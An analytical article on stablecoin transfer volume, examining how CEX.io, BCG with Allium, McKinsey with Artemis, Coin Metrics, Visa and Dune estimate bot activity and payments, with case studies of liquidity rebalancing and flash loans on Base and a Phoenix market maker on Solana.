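USDC accounts for most of the bot volume. crypto.news reports that USDC made up 63% of raw volume in the third quarter of 2025 and USDT 32.5%. It also says USDC's bot activity "rose by 80% to 83%", which probably means that bots' share of USDC volume rose from 80% to 83%. If so, USDC bots accounted for about 52% of raw volume, out of the 71% attributed to all bots.

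The other 19 points came from the remaining 37% of volume, so the average bot share for all other coins was about 51%. USDT's bot share would be between 44% and 58% even if bots generated all or none of the smallest coins' volume. By CEX.io's own method, about half of USDT volume still counts as bot activity, though CEX.io is right that USDT is the more organic coin.

The 2024 figures for individual coins are less consistent. Otychenko puts USDC at 70% of all volume and "over 65%" of removed volume, and USDT at more than 68% of adjusted volume. That leaves USDC with at most 32% of adjusted volume, or $2 trillion. To reach 70% of all volume, USDC would have needed about 81% of removed volume, not 65%. The report may have combined data from different providers or periods. The main result holds with either figure, because the filters still removed nearly nine-tenths of USDC's volume.

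### Differences between blockchains

The body of the same report says that *unadjusted* transfers made up over 98% of stablecoin volume on Solana and Base in December 2024, but its summary attributes that 98% to *bots*. These match only if neither chain had any internal transfers. If bots made up 90% of the removed volume on the two chains, as they did overall, their share of total volume would be about 88%.

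FXStreet's *Ethereum reclaims DeFi market as bots drive $480B stablecoin volume* (2025) cites a CEX.io count of 4.84 million bot transfers on Ethereum in May 2025, worth $480 billion, or about $99,000 each on average. An address that makes transfers of this size passes the $10 million limit with its 101st transfer, long before it reaches 1,000 transactions. Three or four transfers a day would be enough, and a person at a trading desk could easily approve that many by hand. The average may hide a mixture of very large and very small transfers, but it suggests that much of the activity on Ethereum is counted as bot activity because of the dollar limit, which is the weaker test of automation.

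There is also good evidence that many of these transfers came from trading programs. Otychenko linked the increase to lower transaction fees. FXStreet reports that swaps between stablecoins made up 37% of Ethereum's DEX volume in April and 32% in May, the first time they had led all categories. Price differences between two dollar coins are tiny, so trading on them is profitable only when fees are low and trades are large. On a $99,000 trade, a difference of 0.01% is worth $9.90 before the pool's charge. The Defiant, a crypto news site, reports an average Ethereum fee of $0.20 for August 2025, after a fall of nearly 40%. A program can watch all day for price differences that would hardly be worth a person's time.

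Stablecoin Insider reports that by the first quarter of 2026 the bot share had reached a record 72% on Ethereum and stood at 54% on Tron. The Tron figure is surprising because the chain carries mostly USDT and many people use it for payments. Dune finds that USDT on Tron moves at a steady rate of about 0.3 times its supply per day, compared with 14 times for USDC on Base. The rate on Base is hard to explain without programs, even allowing for double counting, but the rate on Tron is much weaker evidence of them. Tron's 54% may include many payment companies and currency dealers whose addresses lack labels, and perhaps exchange deposits that Visa no longer counts.

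### Does the rise point to wash trading?

CEX.io said in its report on the third quarter of 2025 that the surge "could raise questions about a potential increase of wash trading" and of transfers without economic value. The concern came from the timing of automated transfers, which ForkLog reports grew most in August and stayed high in September although the market had cooled. Manning warned that bots on this scale could damage users' confidence by raising fears of manipulation.

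The timing is weak evidence because arbitrage needs price differences rather than a rising market, and price differences can appear just as well when traders are selling. CEX.io observed that stablecoins became a tool for moving capital later in the quarter as caution grew, which would also keep volume up. Lower fees are another possible cause, but they don't rule out wash trading because they make it cheaper too.

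CEX.io has described bots more favorably in other publications. In its analysis of August 2025, quoted by The Defiant, it credited them with "a more constructive role" in supplying liquidity for stablecoin trading. Otychenko had earlier listed both harmful uses, such as buying just ahead of someone else's order, and useful ones, such as arbitrage, recurring payments by smart contracts, and services that pay network fees on a user's behalf. These useful activities can all raise the bot share, though none is wash trading.

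The size of the increase also counts against the wash trading theory. The share rose three points from the second quarter to the third, and three points of $15.6 trillion is about $470 billion. To explain the rise on its own, wash trading in a single quarter would have had to be about 180 times Chainalysis's $2.57 billion estimate for all of 2024, although that estimate has narrower coverage.

Dune's breakdown of January 2026 volume also limits how much of it could be wash trading. Dune attributes 61% to DEX liquidity (coins moving in and out of trading pools), 14% to flash loans, 6% to flows through centralised exchanges and only 6% to DEX trading. Adding coins to a pool or repaying a loan is not a sale, so it can't by itself be a wash trade. Such transfers may still have little economic value, and that part of CEX.io's suggestion is better supported.

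CEX.io's data couldn't reveal wash trading even if it were common. Researchers looked for wash trading on Polymarket by examining who traded with whom, while CEX.io's bot share depends on labels and each address's total activity. The share would rise by the same amount whether an arbitrage firm or a wash trader sent an extra $1 billion. A handful of ordinary trading firms could be enough to move the quarterly figure. *Who actually trades stablecoins on a DEX* (Curtis, 2026) found that 0.17% of trading addresses move 63% of DEX stablecoin volume on Ethereum and compatible chains.

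## Two attempts to isolate payments: BCG with Allium, McKinsey with Artemis

CEX.io estimates how much of the filtered-out volume comes from bots. In early 2026 two consulting firms instead used the same data to measure payments. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), working with Allium, found $350 billion to $550 billion in payments in 2025. McKinsey, working with the data firm Artemis, found $390 billion. Each figure is roughly 1% or less of the raw volume its publisher cites, but the rest is not all bot activity.

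### From $62 trillion to $4.2 trillion

Batra and colleagues start from a raw volume of $62 trillion for the year, after removing obvious anomalies such as a $300 trillion batch of coins that the issuer Paxos created by mistake. They divide the $62 trillion as follows.

| Class | Amount in 2025 | What BCG puts in it |
|---|---|---|
| Bots, likely bots and internal transactions | $50 trillion | Known bots, wallets over the activity threshold, and synthetic, bridged or pre-minted tokens |
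| Intermediary transfers | $7.5 trillion | Self-transfers, and all but the largest transfer in each transaction |
| Investment and trading | $1.5 trillion | Money that comes and goes quickly, or moves in irregular amounts |
| Unclear | $950 billion | Transfers with too little history or an unusual pattern |
| Within one exchange | $700 billion | An exchange moving coins between its own wallets |
| Payments | $350–550 billion | Payments for goods and services between different parties |
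| To and from centralised exchanges | $400 billion | Customers' deposits and withdrawals |
| To and from DEXs | $100 billion | Users trading or supplying coins |

The last six classes make up BCG's adjusted volume of $4.2 trillion. BCG calls this "real economic activity", but the label is somewhat too broad because the total includes $700 billion of internal exchange transfers, which BCG describes as mostly neutral in economic terms.

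The $50 trillion is the least informative line in the table because BCG doesn't publish how much of it comes from known bots and how much from wallets that passed the threshold. BCG applies the threshold to "any" 30 days, which could mean that one busy month excludes a wallet's volume for the whole year. That would help explain why BCG's adjusted volume is less than half of the $10 trillion that Visa expected for 2025 using the same data provider.

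The number of transactions falls less steeply than the dollar value. BCG's dashboard shows almost 16 billion transactions in 2025, just under 2 billion after the filters, and about 650 million payments. Payments are about 4% of all transactions but less than 1% of the dollar value. After the filters, they are a third of the transactions and 8% to 13% of the value. The average payment is between $540 and $850, compared with about $3,900 for all transactions.

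### Inferring purpose from behaviour

BCG infers the purpose of a transfer from patterns in size, timing and counterparties, and from whether the money comes back. BCG's *Payment Methodology* lists the pattern for each type of payment:

- **Between businesses:** one-way transfers that recur, go to few counterparties and are of a size that suits invoices.
- **Between consumers:** many small transfers among many counterparties.
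- **From consumers to businesses:** moderate, recurring transfers that flow one way into business wallets.
- **From businesses to consumers:** recurring transfers from one business wallet to many personal ones.

Suppose a wallet sends $12,000 to the same address at the start of each month and nothing comes back. The record would look the same whether a company was paying a supplier or a person was moving part of their income to a second wallet. Applying the rules won't separate the two cases unless a label or the wallets' other activity shows which it is.

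Labels for narrower purposes have even less evidence behind them. Allium's *Field Values Reference* shows that once Allium has classified the sender and receiver, the amount decides the purpose. As the amount rises, the label for a transfer from a business to a consumer changes from micro payout to gig worker or creator payout, then to salary, then to large disbursement. Allium also marks how well the amount fits its calibrated ranges, but a good fit isn't evidence of what the money was for.

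BCG keeps doubtful transfers out of payments. It counts ambiguous ones as investment and trading, and puts those that fit no category in the unclear class. BCG would rather miss some payments than count trades as payments, and describes its estimate as a lower bound. The unclear class is about twice as large as payments, so if half of it were payments, the estimate would rise to between $825 billion and just over $1 trillion.

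Allium's own publications show a similar spread. In its January 2026 report, Allium counted $393.5 billion of payments in 540.7 million transactions for 2025. *Market oversight*, a page on its website, gives $872 billion for the same year. The page doesn't explain the difference, but looser treatment of doubtful transfers could produce a gap this large.

"Lower bound" is still too strong, because the rules can also count transfers that aren't payments. FXC Intelligence, a payments data company, worked with Allium to estimate cross-border stablecoin payments and found that more money went from Mexico to the United States than the other way. Remittances overwhelmingly go from the United States to Mexico, so FXC Intelligence concludes that these transfers are probably not remittances, and that people in Mexico want dollars to save, hold or settle with. If many of them are saving, some of the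 transfers in Allium's payment data are not payments.

Dune's *Commerce flows* describes a more cautious way to present such estimates. Dune first excludes exchange transfers, DEX trades and other non-commercial activity. It then assigns high confidence only to transfers that a payment protocol explicitly identifies, and medium confidence to those that Dune recognises by their behaviour. Nearly all of BCG's payments would be rated medium confidence under this system.

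Automated transfers can show each of BCG's payment signals. BCG treats regular timing and steady recurrence as evidence that a transfer is a payment, and a scheduled program produces both more reliably than someone paying by hand.

### McKinsey's total and the missing $27 trillion

McKinsey compares its $390 billion estimate with reported volumes of up to $35 trillion a year. Crypto Valley Journal's *McKinsey analysis* (2026) outlines the method, in which analysts tagged companies that hold coins for customers, then filtered out trading and high-frequency activity. McKinsey describes what it keeps much as BCG does, including commercial transfers, payroll and remittances. It also counts $4.5 billion of spending on stablecoin cards and about $8 billion of settlement in capital markets. BCG leaves out most card spending because it happens off the blockchain.

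The different periods covered explain little of the $27 trillion gap between the two raw totals. BCG's $62 trillion is for calendar 2025, and Bloomberg reports Artemis's total for the same year as $33 trillion.

A difference in coverage is a more plausible reason. Artemis's total includes $18.3 trillion of USDC and $13.3 trillion of USDT, which leaves $1.4 trillion for all other coins, while Allium covers more than 1,000 stablecoins. But for coverage to explain the whole gap, the smaller coins would need about $30 trillion of volume, nearly as much as USDC and USDT combined, with perhaps an eighth of the supply. Programs that borrow and repay the same coins all day could produce some of that volume.

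Counting rules probably explain much of the rest. BCG's starting total includes every intermediate step of a transaction, as well as bridged and pre-minted tokens that it removes later. A provider that never counted these would start from a much lower figure. Even Allium's raw totals vary. Stablecoin Insider's *Allium Stablecoins Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of $5.6 trillion a month for 2025, or about $67 trillion for the year. Allium's *How BCG built the stablecoin payments data foundation anchoring its digital assets* gives $176 trillion in a subheading and $62 trillion in the text. Neither consulting firm has published a reconciliation, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $27 trillion comes from each cause.

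The gap in raw volume barely affects the payment estimates. If one provider counts an extra $20 trillion of arbitrage and then removes it, its payments total stays the same. But the gap does affect percentages. For example, McKinsey's $390 billion is 1.1% of $35 trillion but 0.6% of BCG's raw volume.

### Why the payment figures agree

McKinsey's $390 billion falls well inside BCG's range, which appears to support the estimate, but the breakdown is less reassuring. The table shows McKinsey's split, from its *Stablecoins find their niche*, alongside an earlier Artemis estimate reported in Payment Expert's *Stablecoin payments hit $122bn annual pace as businesses drive growth* (2025).

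| Type of payment | BCG, calendar 2025 | McKinsey, annual rate | Earlier Artemis estimate, annual rate in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between businesses | $150–230 billion | $226 billion | $76 billion |
| Between consumers | $90–130 billion | $77 billion | $19 billion |
| Consumer to business | $90–130 billion | $76 billion | $18 billion (cards only) |
| Business to consumer | $20–60 billion | $11 billion | $3.3 billion |
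| Total | $350–550 billion | $390 billion | $122 billion |

McKinsey's estimate is near the top of BCG's range for payments between businesses and below BCG's range for the other three categories. The errors partly cancel in the total, whichever firm is making them.

The two totals also cover different periods. BCG adds up a calendar year, while McKinsey's figure is December 2025 multiplied by 12, as CoinGeek's *Stablecoin payment volume rises to $390 billion* and Artemis both indicate. That implies $32.5 billion for December. According to ChainCatcher, monthly payments in the McKinsey and Artemis data were $5 billion in January 2024 and grew fastest in the second half of 2025. Steady percentage growth between those two months would give about $260 billion for calendar 2025, and late acceleration would give less. McKinsey's estimate for the calendar year would therefore probably fall below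 BCG's range.

Growth rates differ even more. McKinsey estimates that payments between businesses rose by 733% in a year, which implies a total of about $27 billion the year before. BCG estimates a rise of about 65%, which implies an earlier total of $90 billion to $140 billion, three to five times McKinsey's. The estimates for 2025 match because McKinsey's series started lower and grew faster, and they would soon diverge again if both trends continued.

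The estimates also conflict on geography. McKinsey traces about $245 billion to senders in Asia, almost all of them in Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, and less than $1 billion to Latin America. FXC Intelligence, using Allium's data, ranks Taiwan, Turkey, Indonesia and Mexico among the top senders of cross-border payments, which it estimates at $135 billion worldwide. With a total that large, Mexico's high rank is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's figure for all of Latin America. FXC Intelligence excludes domestic payments, which could explain some of the difference in Asia but not the difference in Latin America.

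### How independent the estimates are

BCG and McKinsey used different data firms with different address labels, so an exchange wallet mislabelled in Allium's data need not be mislabelled in Artemis's. But Allium also helped develop BCG's method. Max Zevin, who co-wrote the BCG paper, describes working with Allium weekly or even daily to test and refine the classification, so Allium's own figure of $393.5 billion is not a third independent estimate.

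The methods also share their main assumption, that payments have a recognisable pattern and that high-frequency activity isn't payment. If that is wrong for payroll companies or payment processors, both firms will miss the same transfers. Neither firm has published a test against a large set of transfers whose purpose was already known. BCG compared its payment categories with outside data and discussed them with people in the industry, but it hasn't published an error rate.

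Company records are a better check because a payment company knows what its customers are paying for. Artemis' *Stablecoin Payments from the Ground Up* (2025) surveyed 20 such companies and added estimates for 11 more. It attributed $94.2 billion of payments to the 31 companies from January 2023 to February 2025. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Use for Payments Jumps 70% Since US Regulation* (2025) reports that Artemis later put the annual rate at $122 billion, based on just over $10 billion of payments in August 2025.

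Payments are unlikely to have tripled between August and December, so most of the jump to McKinsey's $390 billion probably comes from a change of method. The lower figure is better supported, but it leaves out companies Artemis didn't cover and people who pay each other directly. The remaining $270 billion or so depends much more on inference.

Artemis's data can also support a far higher estimate. Chemaya (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Stablecoin Payment Usage on Ethereum*, counted every direct transfer between externally owned addresses as a payment, with no limit on activity. These transfers made up 47% of USDC and USDT volume on Ethereum from August 2024 to August 2025, or 35% excluding transfers within a single institution. Chemaya presents this as an upper bound. It includes people moving coins between their own wallets, and it counts a transfer from Coinbase to Binance as a payment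 between businesses. McKinsey's 1% covers more blockchains, but most of the gap between 1% and 47% comes from different definitions of a payment.

### The missing withdrawals

One of BCG's results looks wrong. Batra and colleagues mapped more than 130 centralised exchanges and found about $400 billion of deposits in 2025 but only $5 billion of withdrawals.

BCG explains that coins usually enter an exchange once and are then reused for trading on the exchange's own books, so only a small share leaves the exchange. The amount of trading makes heavy reuse plausible. BCG cites CoinDesk figures of $25 trillion in spot trading and $75 trillion in derivatives trading on centralised exchanges over twelve months.

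Reuse doesn't explain where the coins went, though. If $400 billion entered exchanges and $5 billion left, they would have held $395 billion more at the end of the year than at the start. The total stablecoin supply was about $307 billion in December 2025, up roughly $100 billion over the year. Even if exchanges had absorbed that entire increase, about $295 billion more must have left some other way. Exchanges can return coins to the issuer for dollars or send them to DeFi services, neither of which BCG would count as a customer withdrawal, but those routes would have had to carry nearly 60 times as much as withdrawals did.

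The activity threshold offers a simpler explanation, though this is an inference from BCG's published rules that neither BCG nor Allium has confirmed. Suppose 10,000 customers each deposit $500 at an exchange in one month and later withdraw $500. The deposits come from 10,000 wallets that each send one transaction, so all $5 million passes the filter. The withdrawals come from one hot wallet that sends 10,000 transactions, so the filter removes all of them. BCG would record $5 million going in and nothing coming out, although the flows were equal.

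The remaining $5 billion fits too. Spread over 130 exchanges, it is about $38 million each for the year, or $3 million a month. One wallet with few transactions per exchange could send that much without reaching the $10 million limit.

There is some evidence against this explanation. BCG's adjusted volume still includes $700 billion of transfers within exchanges, which BCG describes as movements between hot wallets and cold (offline storage) wallets. Wallets like these easily exceed $10 million in a month. If BCG exempts labelled exchange wallets from the threshold, the threshold can't have removed the withdrawals.

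But much of the $700 billion may have come from customers' deposit addresses, each of which sends little and so would pass the filter. Exchanges commonly give each customer a separate deposit address and later move the coins from there to a main wallet. The $400 billion of deposits alone would generate up to $400 billion of such transfers. This explanation is more likely than an exemption from the filter because it accounts for both the large internal flows and the missing withdrawals.

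The single-direction filter would also remove some withdrawals. Allium's *Exchange Flows Classification* notes that exchanges pay many users in one transaction, and advises analysts to leave this filter off when they study such batches. But the filter is unlikely to be the main reason BCG's withdrawals are only an eightieth of its deposits. If withdrawals follow the power law that Mukhia and colleagues found for stablecoin transfers, with α at 1.5, a large batch is worth on average about twice its largest transfer, so the filter would keep around half the money. Even with α at 1.8, the top of their range, it would keep around a fifth.

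Allium's exchange table keeps the transfers that other tables drop and flags any sender it considers inorganic. Allium could therefore measure how many withdrawals the filter removes by adding them up with and without the flagged senders.

BCG's figures for DEXs have the same imbalance: $90 billion went in and $10 billion came out. BCG says this is because users lock their coins in pools or swap them for other assets. But when one trader swaps USDC for ether, the USDC stays in the pool only until another trader sells ether for it. For BCG's explanation to account for the gap, pools would have had to gain $80 billion in a year, more than a quarter of all stablecoins. Pools are also very busy senders, so the threshold could have removed most of what they paid out.

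The same bias could affect the payment estimate. A shop's customers each pay from a wallet with few transactions, while a company that pays thousands of contractors uses a wallet with many. BCG finds that consumers send businesses two to six times as much as businesses send consumers, and attributes the low payouts to good domestic bank transfers, regulation and tax. The Artemis figures for August 2025 also show very little going from businesses to consumers, so the low share is probably real, though the estimated dollar amount may still be too low.

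### The other 99%

By BCG's count, between 99.1% and 99.4% of raw volume is not payments. That figure includes transfers people make by hand, such as deposits at an exchange, so it does not measure the bot share. Allium's classification has twelve top-level classes, and bots fall into just one of them, along with bridges and other infrastructure.

Nor is 99% an upper limit on automation, since programs also make some of the payments, such as scheduled payroll.

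The $50 trillion that BCG removes first is 81% of raw volume, but that isn't a bot share either. Because so few wallets send most of the money, a limit on busy wallets removes most of the volume almost regardless of who controls them. Chemaya found that the 1,000 largest senders on Ethereum accounted for about 84% of stablecoin volume in July 2025. Those senders surely include trading bots, but they also include institutions whose staff approve large transfers.

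Allium's figures for bots differ widely. Bots make up 5% of its $176 trillion total, but Allium used 40% to 50% for bots and MEV in an illustrative breakdown in September 2026, where it also described classification as "estimation, not fact".

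## USDC on Base and Solana: when a few programs set the total

The estimates so far classify millions of addresses by rule, and they vary greatly with the rule chosen. The evidence for January 2026 is more direct because analysts traced much of that month's record volume to a handful of addresses. In *The Curious Case of USDC on Base*, a report for the data firm Coin Metrics, Ved (2026) counted $8 trillion of adjusted stablecoin transfers that month. USDC on Base accounted for $5.3 trillion of this, with only about $4.1 billion of USDC on the chain, so each dollar moved about 42 times a day on average.

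Large transfers drove the rise. In mid-2025 Base had fewer than 50,000 USDC transfers a day above $100,000, and in January 2026 the daily count peaked above 450,000. Ved looked at balance changes over ten days of that month and found that the five busiest addresses were all part of DeFi activity on Aerodrome, the largest DEX on Base, and Morpho, a lending service. A single Aerodrome pool, where traders swap USDC for ether, accounted for about $6.4 trillion of the $20 trillion of adjusted USDC volume on Base over the previous year.

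### Volume without trades

Liquidity providers supply the coins in a DEX pool and earn a return for doing so. In older pools, traders can use a deposit at any price. In a concentrated pool, the provider chooses a price range, and traders can use the deposit only while the price is within that range.

Aerodrome's concentrated pools use Slipstream, a design from the exchange Velodrome. Velodrome explains that the exchange pays rewards, in its own token, only to staked deposits whose range includes the current price. A deposit outside that range earns no rewards until its owner moves it. The designers knew this could favour professional market makers. They set a minimum range of 2% for pairs such as ether and USDC so that providers would not have to move their deposits constantly, but ether can still cross that range within hours.

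Suppose a program has a deposit containing $5 million of USDC and a similar value of ether:

1. The price of ether approaches the edge of the program's range.
2. The program withdraws its deposit, so the pool sends it $5 million of USDC along with the ether.
3. The program picks a new range around the current price, which needs a slightly different mix, and deposits $4.9 million of USDC with the ether.

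The ledger shows $9.9 million of USDC transfers, though nobody has bought or sold anything and the pool has only $100,000 less USDC than before. Visa's single-direction filter would keep $5 million if the program made the transfers in one transaction, and the full $9.9 million if it used two.

The main Aerodrome pool behaved much like this. At its peak in January it handled more than $100 billion of USDC, apparently in one day, while the net daily flow rarely exceeded $20 million in either direction. Most events in the pool's logs are liquidity withdrawals and reward claims rather than swaps. Ved found that five addresses accounted for about 80% of the activity, with tens of thousands of transactions a day. Even if that count is for all five combined, they averaged more than one transaction a minute each, around the clock.

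This rate is better evidence of automation than a dollar limit. Such programs also need little money. Five programs like the hypothetical one could produce 80% of a $100 billion daily total if each completed a round trip every 53 seconds. Together they would use $25 million of USDC, or 0.6% of the coins on Base.

Blockworks (2026) values the tokens that Aerodrome issued as rewards in the second quarter of 2026 at $21.9 million. These modest rewards can sustain a very large volume because moving a deposit costs a program little more than the network fee, which is low on Base. Holders of locked Aerodrome tokens voted each week on which pools would receive the rewards, so providers had a reason to move large deposits at the end of each week.

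### One flash loan on the ledger

Flash loans need even less capital. Morpho's *Flash Loans* describes how a borrower's smart contract requests coins. Morpho sends them and then calls the contract's code, which can do anything with them before Morpho takes them back.

Suppose a program borrows $1 million this way, buys ether with it in one pool and sells the ether for slightly more in another.

| Transfer | USDC moved |
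|---|---|
| Morpho to the borrower's contract | $1,000,000 |
| Borrower's contract to the first pool | $1,000,000 |
| Second pool to the borrower's contract | $1,001,000 |
| Borrower's contract back to Morpho | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $4,001,000 |

The program starts with no USDC and ends with $1,000. The single-direction filter counts only the largest transfer, $1,001,000. This removes three-quarters of the volume but still leaves about $1,000 of volume for every dollar of profit.

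Morpho's sequence includes no fee. Aave's normal fee of 0.05% would be $500 in this example, half the profit, so a free loan makes many more small price differences worth trading on. Ved gives a real example of a $114 million loan, which adds at least $228 million to raw volume. Coin Metrics' *Beneath the Trillions* (August 2026) reports that flash loans on Base exceeded $500 billion on one day in June, about 120 times all the USDC on the chain.

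A person can use a flash loan without a bot. Morpho's listed uses include replacing one kind of collateral with another and building a leveraged position, and a person can do either from an app by approving a single transaction. But people adjusting their own loans are unlikely to account for $500 billion in a day.

### Two meanings of "adjusted"

Coin Metrics calls its $8 trillion figure "adjusted", which might suggest that the company had already removed these movements. For blockchains with accounts, such as Base, Coin Metrics' *Transfer Value* defines the measure as the sum of the coins received each hour by every account whose balance changed over that hour.

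The documentation gives an example with four transfers in one hour. C sends 50 coins to A, A sends 50 to B, B sends 50 to E, and D sends 49 to B. Raw volume is 199. A received 50 and sent 50, so the adjustment removes the 50 it received, leaving an adjusted volume of 149. B passed on 50 of the 99 coins it received, but all 99 still count.

The test is all or nothing, which makes it weak for busy contracts. If a pool takes in $10 billion in an hour and pays out one dollar less, the whole $10 billion counts. Morpho's balance would be unchanged after the hypothetical flash loan, but if any other customer deposited or withdrew USDC in the same hour, the total would include the repayment.

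| | Flash loan | Rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| Program's own USDC at the start | $0 | $5 million |
| Raw volume | $4.0 million | $9.9 million |
| Coin Metrics' adjusted volume | $3.0 million or $4.0 million | $9.9 million |
| After Visa's single-direction filter alone | $1.0 million | $5 million or $9.9 million |

Coin Metrics' rule also appears to remove little on Base. Dune (2026) counted $5.9 trillion of stablecoin transfers there in January without filtering any out, and Coin Metrics' adjusted figure for USDC alone is 90% of that.

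Visa goes much further by also removing labelled bots, exchange flows and very active unlabelled addresses. Its highest monthly total before June 2026 was $1.78 trillion, in February, so its January total was less than a quarter of Coin Metrics' $8 trillion. Comparing Coin Metrics' January record with Visa's February record would suggest that adjusted volume fell by 78% in a month.

Visa's stricter method may still let some flash-loan volume through. Its adjusted total rose by about $690 billion in June, its record month, which also included the $500 billion day of flash loans. If Coin Metrics counted both the borrowing and the repayment, the single-direction filter alone would leave about $250 billion from that day. Visa's labels and activity threshold should remove most of this, but any they missed could explain part of the increase. Neither Visa nor Allium has published a breakdown that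 would show whether this happened.

### How much of Base is plumbing

Ved attributed about half of January's $5.3 trillion to three contracts, apparently Morpho and two Aerodrome pools. In the August report, Coin Metrics puts the share for 2026 at more than 90%. The difference doesn't necessarily mean the programs became that much more dominant, because the first figure is a share of adjusted volume and the second is a share of raw volume.

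A difference in counting could explain nearly the whole gap. Coin Metrics' adjusted measure adds up amounts received. If the January estimate included only what the three contracts received, it left out the almost equal sums they sent back to the programs, and a share of 92% would appear as 46%. Coin Metrics doesn't say whether it counted this way.

Dune's data also suggest that half is too low. Dune attributes $7.2 trillion of January's volume on Solana and Ethereum-type chains to exchange liquidity and flash loans. Apart from Base, those chains carried only about $3.7 trillion. Even if all of that was exchange liquidity and flash loans, the other $3.5 trillion, or 59% of Base's volume, must have been on Base.

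By the end of June, the share was even higher. Dune's *A Behavioral Map of Stablecoins* (2026) classifies about 96% of USDC volume on Base as flash loans and exchange liquidity, and about 79% of USDT volume on Tron as plain transfers. Coin Metrics' breakdown for 2026 shows a similar contrast.

| Coin and blockchain | Exchange liquidity | Flash loans | Centralised exchanges | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
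| USDC on Base | 69% | 23% | – | 8% |
| USDC on Ethereum | 0.3% | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| USDT on Ethereum | 0.3% | 46% | 9% | 45% |
| USDT on Tron | 0.2% | Negligible | 19% | 80% |

Coin Metrics thinks Ethereum's higher fees discourage constant rebalancing. These fees matter less for flash loans, since a borrower can pay a single fee on a loan of $100 million.

Dune reaches its percentages differently from Coin Metrics, which picked out the contracts most likely to produce such volume. According to *Stablecoin Activity Enriched (EVM)*, Dune compares every transfer with lists of known activity and uses a fixed order of priority to choose one category. The exchange liquidity category covers any transfer to or from a DEX contract that isn't a swap, so it could include swaps that Dune failed to recognise. However, Ved's event logs show that liquidity changes do dominate the largest pool.

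Dune sorts transfers by what they do, so the 96% isn't a bot share. Its categories for Ethereum-type chains don't identify who or what approved a transfer. The one exception on Solana is a category in Dune's *Stablecoin Activity Enriched (Solana)* for high-volume automated patterns that fit nowhere else. For Base, the evidence for automation comes from the transaction rates of Ved's five addresses. It is strong for the main Aerodrome pool but weaker for the rest of the chain, where Ved published no comparable counts.

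Tron's 79% doesn't measure human activity either. Plain transfers are close to a remainder, like Coin Metrics' 80%, and both categories would include a payroll program or an unlabeled exchange wallet. CEX.io estimated Tron's bot share at 54% in the first quarter of 2026. If the 79% and the 54% applied to the same volume, at least 33% of it would be plain transfers that CEX.io counts as bot activity. Tron may therefore have a lot of automation even though it has very little DeFi.

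### One trader on Solana

Solana had a similar episode two years earlier. DL News' *Solana stablecoin volume just hit a record $144bn. Or did it?* reports that weekly stablecoin transfers there rose from about $33 billion at the start of December 2023 to $144 billion less than eight weeks later. Analysts at Sphere compared the volume with Visa's. Most of the Solana volume came from Phoenix, a DEX that settled only $670 million of trades in the week ending 28 January.

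Phoenix matches buy and sell orders instead of using pools, and at the time traders had to deposit coins in a market before placing orders there. Eugene Chen, a co-founder of Phoenix's developer Ellipsis Labs, told DL News that market makers kept depositing and withdrawing coins to place orders in different markets. Each deposit or withdrawal transferred USDC but was not itself a trade.

Solana's stablecoin transfer volume kept growing, exceeding $500 billion in three separate weeks of May 2024, then fell to about $43 billion a week by the second half of June, according to Blockworks' *Solana’s stablecoin transfer volume drop-off* (2024). Blockworks traced nearly half of May's volume to one address, and Ellipsis Labs confirmed that the address belonged to a market maker on Phoenix. The market maker appears to have repeatedly deposited and withdrawn its entire USDC balance until it changed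 its strategy.

The balance didn't have to be large. Half of a $500 billion week is about $36 billion a day, and a trader with $1 million could reach roughly that by moving it in and out every five seconds. If each deposit and withdrawal was a separate transaction, Visa's single-direction filter would remove none of this volume. The activity threshold would work much better, since the trader would pass $10 million in under a minute.

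But losing a trader with half the volume wouldn't explain the whole collapse. It would have cut a $500 billion week to $250 billion, still nearly six times the level in late June. Either this address had a much larger share in the peak weeks than in May as a whole, or other traders cut back at the same time.

The episode probably also raised the best-known bot statistic, the "more than 90%" share in headlines about Visa's figures for April 2024. That month fell between the first reports about Phoenix and the peak in May, and transfers of this kind would have increased raw volume but not adjusted volume.

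Solana set another record in February 2026, with $650 billion in stablecoin volume, more than double the previous record from October. The Block's *Solana stablecoin volume hits record $650 billion in February* (2026) cites Allium data from the investment firm Grayscale, which ranked Solana first among all blockchains that month and credited growing retail payments. The $650 billion must be filtered volume, since Dune had counted nine times as much on Base in January. Payments may have contributed to the record, but The Block gives no breakdown by address, and after 2024 the largest addresses are the first place to look for a cause.

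### Comparing one month with another

When a few programs produce most of the volume, a change in their behaviour can look like a change in the whole market. USDC volume on Base fell from $5.3 trillion in January, as measured by Coin Metrics, to $2.6 trillion in June, as measured by Dune. Coin Metrics had removed some transfers and Dune had not, so the true fall was probably somewhat larger. Yet Visa's adjusted total for all stablecoins was higher in June than in January, and the half-year was a record by that measure. Neither measure is much of a guide to how many people were using stablecoins.

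January's surge added roughly $2.7 trillion to USDC volume on Base. If CEX.io counted all of that as bot activity and nothing else changed, the surge would have raised its estimate of the bot share in the first quarter of 2026 from 70% to about 73%. This is roughly half of the reported rise to 76%, and Visa's rule change or other trading could explain the rest.

A few programs can also determine much of the volume that companies report. According to Coin Metrics, Circle, which issues USDC, reported that the coin's on-chain volume grew 151% in a year to $14.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Coin Metrics attributes 67% of USDC volume in 2026 to Base, and more than 90% of that to three contracts, so those contracts handled roughly three-fifths of all USDC volume. The growth could reverse if a few programs changed strategy, even if Circle kept every other customer. That would barely affect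 Circle's revenue, about 95% of which comes from interest and other income on reserves.

Dune identified about $14 billion of commercial payments in USDC during the first half of 2026, equal to about 0.5% of the coin's volume on Base in June alone. Doubling those payments would not have noticeably changed the total.

Dune does not publish its own adjusted figure. Customers choose which categories to exclude, so they can calculate a trend with and without exchange liquidity and flash loans. This is a better way to check a sudden jump than switching to another publisher's total.

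The tracking site DefiLlama records that voting on Aerodrome ended on 22 October 2026, when an upgrade replaced the old system. If competition for weekly rewards caused much of the rebalancing, USDC volume on Base could change abruptly from that date. If the volume stays high, low fees and arbitrage are probably the more important causes.

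## Who trades stablecoins on decentralised exchanges: Crystal's behavioural count

Most of the USDC volume on Base came from flash loans and liquidity deposits, which are not trades. Crystal Intelligence, a company that sells blockchain monitoring, has studied stablecoin trades on DEXs from January 2025 to 25 June 2026. Curtis, who leads one of its products, used data from Crystal and Dune to classify the trading addresses by their behaviour. Curtis calls the figures "directional" and the method a classification rather than a census.

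### Sorting addresses by behaviour

Crystal looks at how often an address trades, on how many days, on how many venues and in what amounts. Machines typically trade on 26 to 28 days a month across 6 to 14 venues, while individuals trade on two or three days a month on one or two venues.

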